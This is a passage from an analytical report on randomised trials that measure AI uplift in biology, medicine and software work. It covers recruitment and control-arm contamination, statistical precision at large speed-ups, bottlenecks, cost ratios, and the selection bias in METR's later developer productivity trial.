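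### Other people and other tasks

Many trials of AI have the same problem. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 practitioners who had run such trials or were running them in the summer of 2025. Many of them could not recruit the people they most wanted to study. Practitioners who study misuse have to rely on students or professionals whose motives differ from an attacker's. One practitioner recruited law students because practising lawyers cost too much.

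Even when researchers find the right people, their skill with AI varies and keeps changing. One practitioner expected someone who had never used generative AI to gain little from it at first, but thought they might succeed six months later. Differences in skill can bias a trial if more of the skilled users end up in one arm. To reduce this risk, researchers can measure skill first and randomise within each level, or train everyone beforehand. Active Site gave all its participants four hours of AI training, which probably reduced some of the differences but didn't make anyone an expert user.

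The trials give mixed evidence on whether beginners or experts benefit more from AI. AI slowed METR's developers down more on the types of task they knew well, which suggests that beginners have more to gain. Hong and colleagues suggest the opposite for biology, because beginners don't know which answers to distrust or what to ask next. Both can be true, because experts gain less from a correct answer but also lose less from a wrong one. The balance depends on how often the model is right and how easily people can spot its mistakes.

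A different task can change the result even when the people and models are similar. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested beginners on biology problems that needed only a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. The AI models were of about the same generation as those Active Site's participants used. Beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four tests for which the researchers had expert scores.

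That gain is well above the range of the pooled estimate for laboratory work. It comes from only ten people, none with a science background, who took all the written and multiple-choice tests, alternating between working with AI and without it. But the gap between the two results is large enough that differences between the tasks probably explain much of it.

In computer-based tasks, too, beginners didn't get everything they could from the models. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often did better than the beginners using them. On one virology test, according to Hindustan Times, experts averaged 22%, beginners with AI 28%, and the latest models alone between 55% and 61%. Part of the gap between the beginners and the models working alone exists because the latter were newer than the models the beginners used. People can therefore do much better with a model than with the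 internet and still get much less out of the model than it can do.

Misuse trials have a further limit, because there are usually several ways to reach a harmful goal. As one of the practitioners told Paskov and colleagues, finding no uplift on one route doesn't rule it out on the others.

### Other tools and later dates

Unlike a drug, an AI model can change during a trial. OpenAI released GPT-5 about two weeks before the Active Site trial ended, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 to participants in the trial's last week. Everyone in the AI arm got access at the same time, so the comparison with the control arm stayed fair, but the result describes a mixture of models. Some changes are harder to notice. One practitioner saw a model start to refuse many more requests after an update, and could no longer use the earlier version. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials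 in AI Evaluation* recommends fixing the model version for the whole study, which makes the result easier to interpret but means that a long study will end with an old model.

The result also depends on which tools the control group has. Programmers already had simpler autocomplete before Copilot, so a trial measures what Copilot adds to that. The control group's tools change as AI spreads into ordinary software. Active Site had to block the AI summaries in search engines to keep its control group free of AI. In the medical trial, the control group could use whatever they liked. If researchers repeated it today with the same instructions, many of them would read an AI summary at the top of their search results, and the measured benefit of a chatbot could shrink even if the chatbot had not become worse.

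People in the control arm may also use AI against the rules, which practitioners call contamination. Suppose AI raises the success rate from 20% to 40%, but a quarter of the control arm secretly uses it. The control arm will succeed 25% of the time, and the measured gain will be 15 points instead of 20. Paying people for good results makes a study more realistic but also gives them a reason to cheat. Practitioners suggest blocking AI on the study's own devices, keeping the arms apart and offering an amnesty at the end for anyone who admits to using AI. In the Active Site trial, four of the 76 people in the control arm admitted to occasional use, and excluding them changed none of the conclusions.

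By the time a trial appears, its models are usually out of date. Bean and colleagues finished collecting data in October 2024 and published in February 2026. The Active Site paper came out six months after its last session. As one practitioner pointed out, repeating a trial on a newer model means recruiting new participants. The new group will probably be more used to AI than the first, so a change in the result won't be due to the model alone.

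Old data can still give some idea of what would change. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026), Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues at the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the think tank RAND re-examined the Active Site transcripts for one task that begins with planning on a computer. Of the 60 people with AI who requested materials, the original analysis counted 56 as having chosen correctly. Only 12 of them completed the task, so lack of manual skill looked like the main obstacle.

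But many of the 56 had requested both right and wrong materials, and their notebooks showed that they then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people began the practical work with a plan that could have succeeded, so the success rate from that point was as high as 41%, rather than 21%. If all 60 had started with a workable plan and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 would have completed the task. That estimate is probably too optimistic, because the people who planned well may also have been better in the laboratory.

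Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes in those transcripts and handle badly written questions better. The researchers expect a new trial to find more uplift. Before this analysis came out, the forecasters were more cautious, with a median forecast for the AI arm of 7% if someone repeated the trial in 2026 and 11% in 2030. For medicine the direction is less clear. Newer models have more knowledge, but the models in the medical trial could already name the right condition, and most of the loss came from the conversation. A newer model would help if its questions were better and its best suggestion were easier to recognise.

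### How a result gets stretched

Readers often drop these limits, and METR has described how it tried to prevent this with its slowdown result. It feared that people would read the trial as proof that AI tools were useless, and it expected the main chart to circulate without the paper. A neutral title would have left people to draw their own conclusions, so METR put the main finding in the title. It also fitted as much context as it could into the title and subtitle, including the developers' experience, the size of their projects and the number of people and tasks.

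METR had learned this when many readers made the opposite mistake with its time-horizon paper. They thought the trend applied to all tasks, but METR was confident about it only for software tasks that a program can score. The paper discussed this limit at length, though METR later wished it had been clearer in places such as the accompanying blog post. Readers applied both results to work the studies didn't cover, so the time-horizon result made AI look more capable than the evidence justified and the other made it look less capable.

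*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* proposes a standard sentence for reporting results that makes it harder to overgeneralize from a trial. The sentence includes the people and task, the kind of AI access, the size of the effect with its interval, the alternative that AI was compared with, and the period. For the Active Site trial, it could read: among 153 people with little laboratory experience, access to mid-2025 AI models multiplied the rate of completing three core tasks by an estimated 0.79 (interval 0.24 to 2.62) over eight weeks, compared with the internet alone. The summary "AI doesn't help beginners do biology" omits nearly all of these details.

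The guidelines also recommend treating a new effect of AI as established only if its p-value is below 0.005, instead of the usual 0.05. The slowdown METR measured has a p-value of roughly 0.03, so it would count only as suggestive. The stricter threshold reduces false alarms, but small trials would miss even more real effects than they do now. Nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines improves studies.

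### Why there are so few of these trials

Righetti ran the biology trial and published several lessons from it with METR. The first is that such trials take too long to run before every model release. A developer typically has a few days to a few weeks between the end of training and the planned release, but the trial took eight weeks, and four new frontier models came out during it. He therefore proposes running large trials about twice a year, alongside the quick benchmark tests that developers do for every model.

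This would work only if developers can correct a mistake after release. If a trial shows that a model is more dangerous than its developer thought, the company can tighten the safeguards on a model that runs on its own servers, but not on one whose weights people have already downloaded. Six months is also a long time between trials, because time horizons on software tasks would roughly triple in that period at the doubling time of 3.6 months in METR's latest update.

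Money is a smaller obstacle to such trials than finding people who can run them. This trial cost $1.9 million. Righetti puts the cost of LAB-Bench, a well-known set of biology questions, at $2.9 million, and that of a virology test at about $0.4 million. Most of the trial's cost is fixed, so testing another model on participants who are already there adds little. Four people worked on the trial full-time for more than a year, designing and piloting the tasks, getting ethical approval and recruiting participants. Righetti thinks a permanent team could work faster, and he hopes Active Site will become one. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but the long list of practical problems in the interviews by Paskov and colleagues supports his view that an experienced team would help.

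More staff would not solve every problem. Righetti expects trials with teams of experts to be much harder, because experts are difficult to recruit and there is no agreed measure of success for research that nobody has done before. He also warns that trials may understate what a model makes possible, because users take time to learn to use it and other companies may need months to build useful tools around it. He therefore wants developers to have safeguards ready before a trial shows that they are needed.

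## What can a study still detect when AI makes work many times faster?

Field experiments have an advantage over benchmarks as models improve, because a speed-up has no maximum. Once a model has solved every task in a benchmark, later models can't score higher, but they may still halve the time a job takes, and then halve it again. Becker makes this argument for studying real work, and illustrates it with hypothetical speed-ups that grow from 1.5x or 2x to 3x, 4x or 5x. Becker's own trial had measured a slowdown.

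### Precision at five times the speed

Researchers can estimate a speed-up from the logarithms of task times, as METR did in its early-2025 trial. If AI divides every task time by five, every logarithm falls by 1.61, and the spread of the logarithms doesn't change. The standard error depends on that spread and the number of tasks, so a study can estimate a large speed-up as precisely as a small one. Near a benchmark's ceiling, by contrast, the differences between models shrink faster than the standard error does.

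METR's 95% interval ran from a 2% to a 39% increase in task time. That corresponds to a standard error of (ln 1.39 − ln 1.02) ÷ 3.92, or about 0.08. With the same standard error, a true speed-up of 5x would have an interval from

5 ÷ e^(1.96 × 0.08) to 5 × e^(1.96 × 0.08)

or roughly 4.3x to 5.8x. A trial with only 16 developers could therefore tell 5x from 3x easily. If two such trials measured 4x for one tool and 5x for another, the results would be about two standard errors apart, right at the usual threshold for significance.

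This assumes that AI doesn't make task times more variable, but it may well do so. If the logarithms of task times were twice as spread out with AI as without it, the standard error would rise to about 0.12 and the interval would widen to between 3.9x and 6.3x, which would still be a useful result.

When AI greatly speeds up some tasks but doesn't help with others, an average speed-up can overstate the total time saved. Suppose every task takes an hour by hand, and AI does half of them 25 times faster but has no effect on the other half. Averaging the logarithms of the speed-ups gives an overall speed-up of 5x. A hundred such tasks now take 52 hours instead of 100, a speed-up of only 1.9x. The first figure describes the typical proportional change in a task, while an employer who pays for hours needs the second. The two figures can differ more as the speed-ups get larger, so a study should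 report both.

Small timing errors also matter more. With a 20x speedup, a two-hour task takes six minutes. A developer who forgets to record one minute of set-up then understates the time by 17%, compared with less than 1% when doing the task by hand.

### The part of the job AI doesn't speed up

Even a precise estimate may barely move when AI improves, because most jobs include work that AI doesn't accelerate. If AI makes a share f of the old job s times faster and leaves the rest alone, then

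whole-job speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f/s)

Computer scientists know this formula as Amdahl's law. For example, suppose a developer spends half of a 40-hour week writing code. If AI makes the coding five times faster, the same work takes 24 hours, a speed-up of 1.67x. If a much better AI makes the coding 20 times faster, the work takes 21 hours, a speed-up of 1.90x. Even instant coding would only bring the speed-up to 2x.

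A fourfold improvement in the AI has raised the total by only 14%. Two trials as precise as METR's would probably miss that increase, because their results would differ by only 1.2 standard errors. The improvement would be easy to detect if the researchers timed the coding separately with the same precision, because the difference would then be about 12 standard errors.

The rest of the job may also take more time, as reviewing did at the company that set out to double its merged pull requests. For the developer with the 40-hour week, three extra hours of review would cancel the whole gain from the better AI.

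If AI accelerated 90% of the job instead of half, the same improvement from 5x to 20x would raise the total from 3.6x to 6.9x. A trial restricted to coding tasks can therefore measure a large speed-up accurately but give little evidence of how much more a developer gets done in a week, unless the researchers also record how the developer spends the rest of the week.

### What the control arm costs

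To measure a speed-up directly, someone has to do comparable work without AI. Fifty tasks that each take 20 hours by hand cost $150,000 at the $150 an hour that METR paid its developers. If AI makes the work 20 times faster, fifty similar tasks with AI cost only $7,500 in wages. Nearly all the money and time therefore goes on the control tasks, which are done without AI. Ten developers would each need two and a half full working weeks to complete their share of them.

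If the logarithms of these longer times vary as much as in METR's trial, a study with fifty tasks per arm would have a standard error of about 0.12 on the log scale. It could distinguish a 5x speedup from a 2x speedup, but not from a 4x one.

Researchers can reduce the cost by assigning fewer tasks to the control arm. When control tasks cost 20 times as much as tasks with AI, the cheapest design has about 4.5 times as many tasks with AI (the square root of 20). With 31 control tasks and 137 with AI, the trial would be as precise as with 50 of each, and wages would fall from $157,500 to about $114,000. This helps, but long tasks remain expensive. At a 20x speedup, a task that takes a full day with AI takes 160 hours by hand, and 50 of those would cost $1.2 million for the control arm alone. Many people also now refuse to work without AI at any normal rate of pay.

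### Which tasks to count

The size of a speed-up depends on how often people do each kind of task. Suppose AI cuts task A from 10 hours to 1 and leaves task B at 10 hours. Someone who does one of each now needs 11 hours instead of 20, a speed-up of 1.82x. But because A now takes so little time, they may start doing ten As for every B. That work takes 20 hours with AI and would have taken 110 without it, so the speed-up is 5.5x.

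The first figure uses the old mix of tasks and the second uses the new one. Neither is wrong, as with METR's engineer who writes documents and pull requests, and the gain in value usually lies somewhere between them. But the measured speed-up can triple without any change in the AI or in how well people use it on either task.

METR's trial fixed the list of tasks before randomisation, which kept the two arms comparable. Fixing the list doesn't make trials from different years comparable, because people who have worked with AI for a year will list different tasks. Researchers can report the speed-up separately for each kind of task, so that readers can weight the results by the old mix of tasks, the new one or their own.

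Comparing the time a task takes with AI to the time it would take by hand doesn't measure time saved if nobody would attempt the task without AI. METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) gives examples from his own workplace, such as a tool that diagrams a project's tasks and their dependencies, or redoing all of a project's statistics for a single sanity check. Suppose such a tool takes an hour to build with AI and would take 25 hours by hand. The ratio is 25x, but nobody saved 24 hours, because nobody would have spent 25 hours on it. We know only that the tool was probably worth more than an hour of someone's time and less than 25.

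Some tools are worth building only with AI. In a randomised trial, a developer assigned to work without AI would sensibly drop such a task, leaving no control time to compare. Excluding these tasks gives a usable ratio of times with and without AI for the remaining work, but it ignores much of what AI has changed. Researchers could instead ask people how many hours of ordinary work they would give up to keep the tool, although the answers would be opinions rather than measured times.

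### Hours, days and dollars

Working hours, calendar time and cost tend to fall together when one person does one task at a time, but not when agents work in parallel. Suppose a job takes a developer 20 hours by hand and costs $3,000. With several agents, the developer spends two hours giving instructions and checking results, and the agents take ten hours from start to finish. The job then costs $1,000, of which $300 is for the developer's time and $700 is for computing.

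| Measure | By hand | With agents | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human working time | 20 hours | 2 hours | 10x |
| Working hours from start to finish | 20 hours | 10 hours | 2x |
| Total cost | $3,000 | $1,000 | 3x |

A manager who is short of developers will care most about the first ratio, a customer waiting for the product about the second, and whoever pays the bills about the third. A study that reports only "a 10x speed-up" leaves out most of the result. The first ratio also depends on what the developer does while the agents run. They save the full 18 hours if they finish other work in that time, but far less if they mostly watch the screen.

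Costs can fall much further than working time. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, estimates that frontier models complete tasks at their 50% time horizon for roughly 3% of what people would cost, a ratio of about 33x. The estimate doesn't measure how long people wait for the work or how much checking it needs.

Kwa draws a related distinction between serial and parallel uplift in research. AI that gives a 4x serial uplift is as useful as having every researcher do everything four times as fast, while AI that gives a 4x parallel uplift is as useful as having four times as many researchers. Parallel uplift is usually less useful than serial uplift of the same size, because some steps must wait for the results of others. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* offers a similar test for claims of large gains. Read straightforwardly, a company's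 claim of 4x productivity implies that it should be indifferent between having the AI and having technical staff who do four hours' work in every hour without tiring. That is a much stronger claim than saying that staff finish many tasks four times as fast.

### From eight times the code to twice the research

If timing people is too expensive, researchers can try to infer a speed-up from how much those people produce. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's developers produced on average eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as they did before coding agents. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In a note from July 2026, Kwa argues that the increase still implies that coding agents alone more than double what a researcher at the company achieves.

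He assumes that a researcher's output Y depends on the amount of code, q₁, and of everything else, q₂, such as thinking, writing and talking to colleagues. In the simplest version, which economists call a Cobb–Douglas function,

Y = q₁^β × q₂^(1−β)

where β is the share of their time that researchers spent coding before AI. Kwa sets it at one half, roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable. If code rises by a factor M and everything else stays the same, output rises by M^β. With M at 8, that is the square root of 8, or 2.83x.

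The bottleneck formula gives a much smaller speedup. If half the job becomes eight times faster, the whole job becomes only 1.78x faster. The results differ because the bottleneck formula assumes that more code is useless without more of the other work, and vice versa. In Kwa's version, extra code can partly make up for a shortage of other work, for example if a researcher tests five variants of an idea instead of spending a day deciding which is best.

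Kwa then replaces this assumption with a more general one. A parameter σ sets how easily code can substitute for other work: 0 gives the bottleneck formula, 1 gives Cobb–Douglas, and higher values mean easier substitution. If g is the speed-up in coding itself and researchers divide their time in the best way, the uplift U and the increase in code are

U = [β g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

M = g^σ ÷ U^(σ−1)

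Nobody has measured g or σ, but an eightfold increase in code allows only certain combinations of them.

| σ | Coding speed-up needed for 8x code | Share of time spent coding with AI | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114x | 3.5% | 2.56x |
| 0.5 | 23.3x | 17% | 2.75x |
| 1 | 8x | 50% | 2.83x |
| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91x |
| 3 | 4.2x | 95% | 3.07x |

If code were a poor substitute for other work, researchers would spend less of their time coding as it got faster, so an eightfold increase in code output would require an enormous speed-up. A modest speed-up would be enough if code were a good substitute, because researchers would then code nearly all day. These two effects on the uplift almost cancel when M, the multiple of code output, is close to e² (about 7.39), so the uplift hardly changes with how well code substitutes for other work. An eightfold increase does rule out a strict bottleneck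 in this model, since code output could then at most double.

Kwa also considers the likely case that AI helps less with high-stakes code. If low-stakes code took half of all coding time before AI, an eightfold increase in total code would mean a 22.6x speed-up on that half and 2.8x on the rest, for an uplift of 2.49x. The uplift ranges from 2.33x to 2.66x across the shares he finds plausible.

The result is much more sensitive to β. Kwa keeps β at one half and acknowledges that a thorough analysis should vary it. If researchers had spent a third of their time coding, his simplest version would give 2x, and a quarter would give 1.68x. He also assumes that AI helps only with code, but even a 1.3x speed-up on the other work would raise his estimate from 2.83x to 3.22x.

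A larger doubt is whether a line of code still accomplishes as much as it used to. In METR's early-2025 trial, Kwa compared the ten developers who had tasks both with and without AI, and found that they added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use it. Dividing Anthropic's eightfold increase by his central estimate of 1.83 reduces it to 4.4x and lowers the uplift to between 1.84x and 2.08x. He doubts that longer code explains much more than that, because AI already wrote most of the code in late 2025, when output was 2.5 times its old level. Output then rose to 5.8 and then 8 times the old level, and most of that later growth can't come from replacing human-written code with longer AI-written code.

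Researchers may also write code that contributes little, or spend more time coding because it has become more fun. Either would break the assumption that they divide their time to produce as much research as possible, which Kwa needs to infer the value of code from its quantity. His colleague Nate Rush thinks these problems could be enough to defeat the argument. If AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and half of it has very little value, the eightfold increase in code is only about a 2.5x increase in useful code, which implies an uplift of roughly 1.6x. Rush also finds an uplift of 2x plausible, but objects to inferring it from a single metric.

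Kwa's central estimate of about 2.5x is a reasonable guess, but the table's apparent precision comes from the economic model. The argument shows convincingly that uncertainty about substitution matters less than one might expect. It can't show that the extra code is useful. Having independent engineers grade a sample of the code for value would help answer that question more than a better production function would.

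Making researchers faster also doesn't speed up a company's progress by the same factor, because experiments need computing power. Kwa cites a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research in which research speed is proportional to serial labour speed to the power 0.55. An uplift of 2.83x would then make overall progress 1.77x faster, and doubling the speed of progress would take an uplift of 3.52x.

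METR later investigated Anthropic's progress with access to internal data. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that scores on Anthropic's index of many benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), and that METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. This loosely fits Kwa's estimate. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most useful, and that METR treated staff estimates of up to 12x as very weak evidence. The comparison also assumes that a point on the index always represents the same amount of progress.

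### Is a speed-up a true scale?

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI has this property. To say that progress has doubled, we need an interval scale, on which every step is the same size, as with degrees Celsius. To say that one model is twice as capable as another, we need a ratio scale, which also has a true zero. The Kelvin scale has one but Celsius doesn't, so 2°C isn't twice as hot as 1°C.

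Lewis separates two inferences that people often conflate, one from a score to the thing it measures and another from that thing to what we care about. Someone who gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test is probably better at maths than someone who gets 4, but it would be absurd to call them 50% better. Both inferences preserve the ranking, but they may not preserve the size of the gaps. Indexes that combine many benchmarks have the same weakness, because the size of a gap depends on the curve that the statistician assumes between ability and score.

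Time horizons have a true zero, and one can be twice as long as another, but Lewis thinks equal increases in horizon don't represent equal increases in capability either. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and Claude Opus 4.6 had one of 719 minutes. If capability were proportional to the horizon, the gain between those two models would be larger than all previous AI progress combined. He suggests that the time a person needs for a task rises exponentially with its difficulty, so exponential growth in horizons may reflect steady growth in ability.

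A speed-up passes the first of Lewis's two steps because every hour is the same length and zero hours means no time, so a 2x speed-up halves the time. If a study claims only that certain people did certain tasks in half the time, it doesn't need the second step, because that ratio is what the researchers wanted to know.

A speed-up doesn't measure how capable the AI is. Lewis points out that response time in people is a true ratio scale, but answering twice as fast doesn't make someone twice as clever. In the example of the developer's 40-hour week, an AI that was four times as fast at coding raised the whole-job speed-up by only 14%, and it would have raised it by much more in a job with more coding. The same improvement in the AI's ability can therefore produce almost any change in the speed-up, depending on the job, the person and the tools around them.

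Doubling the speed of work also saves less time when the work is already fast. On a ten-hour job, going from 1x to 2x saves five hours, but going from 5x to 10x saves one. Whether the second improvement matters as much as the first depends on how many such jobs people want done. Speed-ups are therefore still useful evidence under Lewis's argument, but it limits what a rising series of them can show. If trials found 2x one year and 4x the next, they would show that the work had become twice as fast, but not that AI had become twice as good or that its progress was accelerating.

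Lewis regards economic measures as the least bad option. Willingness to pay for a better model shows what the improvement is worth to the buyer, though not how much more capable the model is. He adds that prices and productivity figures also have measurement problems.

### Comparing costs instead of times

A time ratio also assumes that the work is equally good with and without AI. Tom Cunningham of METR (2026) avoids this assumption in *Metrics of Agent Ability* by comparing whole curves. A(x) is the score an agent reaches by spending x, in time or money, and H(x) is the score a person reaches with the same spending. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, likewise describes capability as a curve over computing budgets rather than a single score.

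Most of the familiar measures take one point or one distance from these curves, and several stop working as agents improve.

| Measure | How to read it from the curves | When it stops working |
|---|---|---|
| Score at a fixed budget | A(x) at one chosen x | Strong agents all reach the maximum, or scores keep rising with a larger budget |
| Cost of a fixed score | The x at which A(x) reaches the target | The agent can't reach the target at any price |
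| Human-equivalent effort | What a person must spend to match the agent's score | No person can match it |
| Expenditure horizon | The largest budget at which the agent still matches or beats people | The agent wins at every budget |
| Human-relative cost | Human cost of a target score ÷ agent cost of the same score | Either side can't reach the target |

Cunningham singles out the last measure because it remains useful when agents beat people at every budget. Suppose an expert needs $1,000 to score 60 on a task and $4,000 to score 80, while an agent needs $50 and $1,000 for the same scores. If the agent is also ahead at every other budget, its expenditure horizon has no finite value. But its human-relative cost is still 20x for a score of 60 and 4x for a score of 80. If a later agent reached 80 for $500, the figure for 80 would double to 8x.

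The example also shows that the ratio depends on the target score. It is constant across scores only if the agent's curve has the same shape as the human one, at proportionally lower expenditure. A single figure such as "20x cheaper" can therefore be true of mediocre work but badly wrong for excellent work. When expenditure means time, the human-relative cost is the speed-up from handing over the whole task, at a stated level of quality.

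Comparing costs in money accounts for everything the work uses. When METR (2026) tried agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, experiments made up around 70–90% of the cost of most runs, which a comparison of working hours would have missed. But costs also depend on prices, so a fall in the price of computing could raise the ratio without any improvement in the model.

These curves usually compare an agent alone with a person alone. Cunningham says researchers can also draw a curve for people working with agents, but measures that compare the team with people alone may again become useless if the team always wins. METR thinks an experiment comparing people with and without AI would be the ideal way to estimate that curve, but difficult to organise. An easier approximation, which Cunningham finds in the GDPval benchmark, combines how often a model's work beats an expert's with the time and cost of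 generating the work, reviewing it and redoing the failures.

Few tasks may have a cost ratio close to 1. Cunningham (2026) argues in *Expenditure on Agents* that agents broadly either do a task more cheaply than people or can't do it at all. If so, it is more useful to measure the share of the work that agents can do, which is f in the bottleneck formula if people do the rest by hand. When f is 50%, raising the speed-up on that half from 20x to infinity raises the whole-job speed-up only from 1.90x to 2x. If agents stay at 20x but do 60% of the job, the whole-job speed-up is 2.33x.

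## What happens when people will no longer work without AI?

To measure AI's total effect directly, researchers need people who will do some comparable work without it, and by late 2025 METR was having trouble finding them. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second trial, which METR began in August 2025 to see how AI's effect had changed since it measured the slowdown. The trial was larger and covered newer tools, but METR considers its data an unreliable guide to how much AI was speeding developers up, because many of the developers and tasks with the most to gain from AI were missing.

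### The late-2025 results

The trial has data on 57 developers, 143 code repositories and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial. METR recruited the other 47 from a wider range of open-source projects, including smaller and newer ones. METR again randomised AI access task by task, but cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour.

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval | Speed-up |
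|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84x |
| Returning developers, late 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22x |
| New developers, late 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04x |

Both of the new intervals include zero, so the trial doesn't establish that AI saved time. Weighting the two groups by their precision gives an overall time reduction of about 6%, with a rough interval from 16% less time to 5% more.

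There is somewhat better evidence that something had changed since early 2025. On a logarithmic scale, the returning developers' result is about 2.3 standard errors from the first trial's, if we treat the two as independent. But six of the original sixteen developers are missing from the second trial, so the groups aren't quite comparable. METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year before. It bases this on conversations with participants, and treats the trial as only very weak evidence for the size of the increase.

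The new group's estimated gain is lower than the other group's, but the difference is only about one standard error, so it could easily be chance. One might expect the new group to gain more because its projects are smaller and newer, and in the first trial, large codebases and the developers' familiarity with them appeared to contribute to the slowdown.

### Missing developers

During 2025, more open-source developers started using coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex, and more of them told METR that they wouldn't want to do half of their work without AI. One participant compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to Uber.

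The more AI speeds people up, the more output they lose by joining such a trial. Suppose a developer does half of their tasks without AI, and AI makes the other half s times faster. They then complete 2/(s + 1) as many tasks per hour as they would using AI for all of them. That fraction is 91% at a speed-up of 1.2x and a third at 5x.

A hypothetical price shows how the pay cut could have mattered. If an hour of unaided work is worth $100 to each developer, taking part costs them:

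| Speed-up from AI | Value of a usual hour, with AI | Value of an hour in the trial | Loss per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2x | $120 | $109 | $11 |
| 2x | $200 | $133 | $67 |
| 5x | $500 | $167 | $333 |

The first two developers come out ahead by joining at $150 an hour, but only the first does at $50. METR thinks higher expectations of AI were the main reason for the missing developers and tasks, and that the lower pay probably contributed.

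The measured speed-up is probably too low because some of the people keenest on AI didn't join the study, but nobody can say by how much. People decide whether to join based on how much they expect AI to help or how much they enjoy using it, and developers in the first trial expected AI to speed them up when it was slowing them down. So some of those who stayed away may have gained no more speed from AI than those who joined.

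### Missing tasks

Developers who did join chose which tasks to submit, so they could still leave out the ones they most wanted to use AI for. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they left out some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand, a 10x speed-up if the developer's estimate was right.

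This also makes the measured speed-up too low, and here the direction of the bias is clearer. In the first trial, developers overestimated how much AI would help but were roughly right about which tasks it would help more, so the tasks they hold back are probably ones where AI helps more.

The effect can be large. In a hypothetical set of 100 tasks that each take ten hours by hand, AI speeds up 60 by a factor of 1.2 and the other 40 by a factor of 5, and developers withhold 30 of those 40.

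| Tasks | Number | Hours by hand | Hours with AI | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 1,000 | 580 | 1.72x |
| Submitted to the study | 70 | 700 | 520 | 1.35x |
| Withheld | 30 | 300 | 60 | 5x |

The withheld tasks make up 30% of the work but 57% of the hours that AI saves. Randomisation can't correct for their absence, because developers choose which tasks to submit before tasks are randomised. The study is internally valid, since 1.35x is correct for the 70 tasks it includes, but that figure is wrong for all 100 tasks together.

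METR's regression averages the logarithms of task times instead of adding up hours, which makes the bias larger in this example. The regression would give 1.47x, while the average over all the tasks is 2.12x.

Better AI can lower the measured speed-up. Suppose a new model raises the gain on the second group from 5x to 20x, and developers then withhold all 40 of those tasks from the study. The true speed-up rises from 1.72x to 1.92x, while the study's result falls from 1.35x to 1.2x. METR expects selection to get worse as models improve, so a series of trials with this design could miss the trend they were meant to track.

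METR's developers probably withheld fewer tasks than the example assumes, because the 30–50% is a share of developers, not of tasks. If 40% of developers each held back a quarter of their tasks, only a tenth of all tasks would be missing. METR judges that selection affected a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias, but adds that the missing minority includes the heaviest AI users, who may be the most interesting ones.

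### Unfinished work, uneven quality and overlapping hours

METR found several other problems, which it considers less severe. Some developers left tasks unfinished when they had to work without AI, which probably also makes AI look less useful. The regression removes part of this bias by comparing tasks with similar forecasts, so abandoned tasks that developers had always expected to be long cause little bias. Tasks that turn out harder than expected cause more. A developer with AI may finish such a task, and its long time is included in the average, while a developer without AI gives up and the time is left out.

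The developer who finished none of the tasks assigned to be done by hand is a harder case. All of that person's recorded times are with AI, so we can use them to estimate AI's effect only by comparing them with other people's times. AI will look worse than it is if the developer usually takes longer than forecast, and better if the developer is usually quicker.

Some developers said that the finished code differed depending on whether they had used AI, for example in how many tests or how much documentation they wrote. Comparing completion times understates the benefit of AI if developers used it to add useful tests, and overstates the benefit if they saved time by accepting sloppier code.

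Recorded times are also unreliable for people who use several agents at once, because they often work on something else while an agent runs. Suppose a developer supervises agents on two tasks, finishes both in two hours, and would have needed two hours for each by hand. If they record two hours for each task, the data will show no speed-up, although they did four hours' work in two. If they record only the time spent typing instructions, they may leave out time spent checking the results or getting back into the task, which makes the measured speed-up too high. METR doesn't say which of these errors was more common.

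Engineers' dependence on AI may also bias results in the opposite direction from selection. *cyborg evals*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that nearly all software engineers now depend on language models and have become slower without them. In its hypothetical example, a task that took people eight hours in 2024 now takes them 20 hours without AI and four with it. Measured against today's control arm, the speed-up is 5x, but engineers have gained only 2x since 2024.

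The 5x figure is the right one for estimating what an employer would lose if the AI went down tomorrow, and the 2x for estimating how much AI has added since 2024. The post doesn't measure how much slower engineers have become, and its eight and 20 hours are only an illustration. But if METR's returning developers had got out of practice between the two trials, their slower work without AI accounts for part of the change from a slowdown to an apparent speed-up.

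METR calls its estimate a likely lower bound on how much AI was helping these developers. That is reasonable because selection, probably the largest bias, makes AI look less useful. But the true effect could still be smaller than estimated, because chance alone could have moved the estimates by several percentage points and not all of the other errors make AI look less useful.

### An independent reanalysis

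In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) used METR's published data to examine whether AI helped some tasks and developers much more than others. If AI helped them all about equally, losing a few tasks or developers from the experiment would hardly affect the result. TFD estimates that AI cut task time by 6% across the whole sample.

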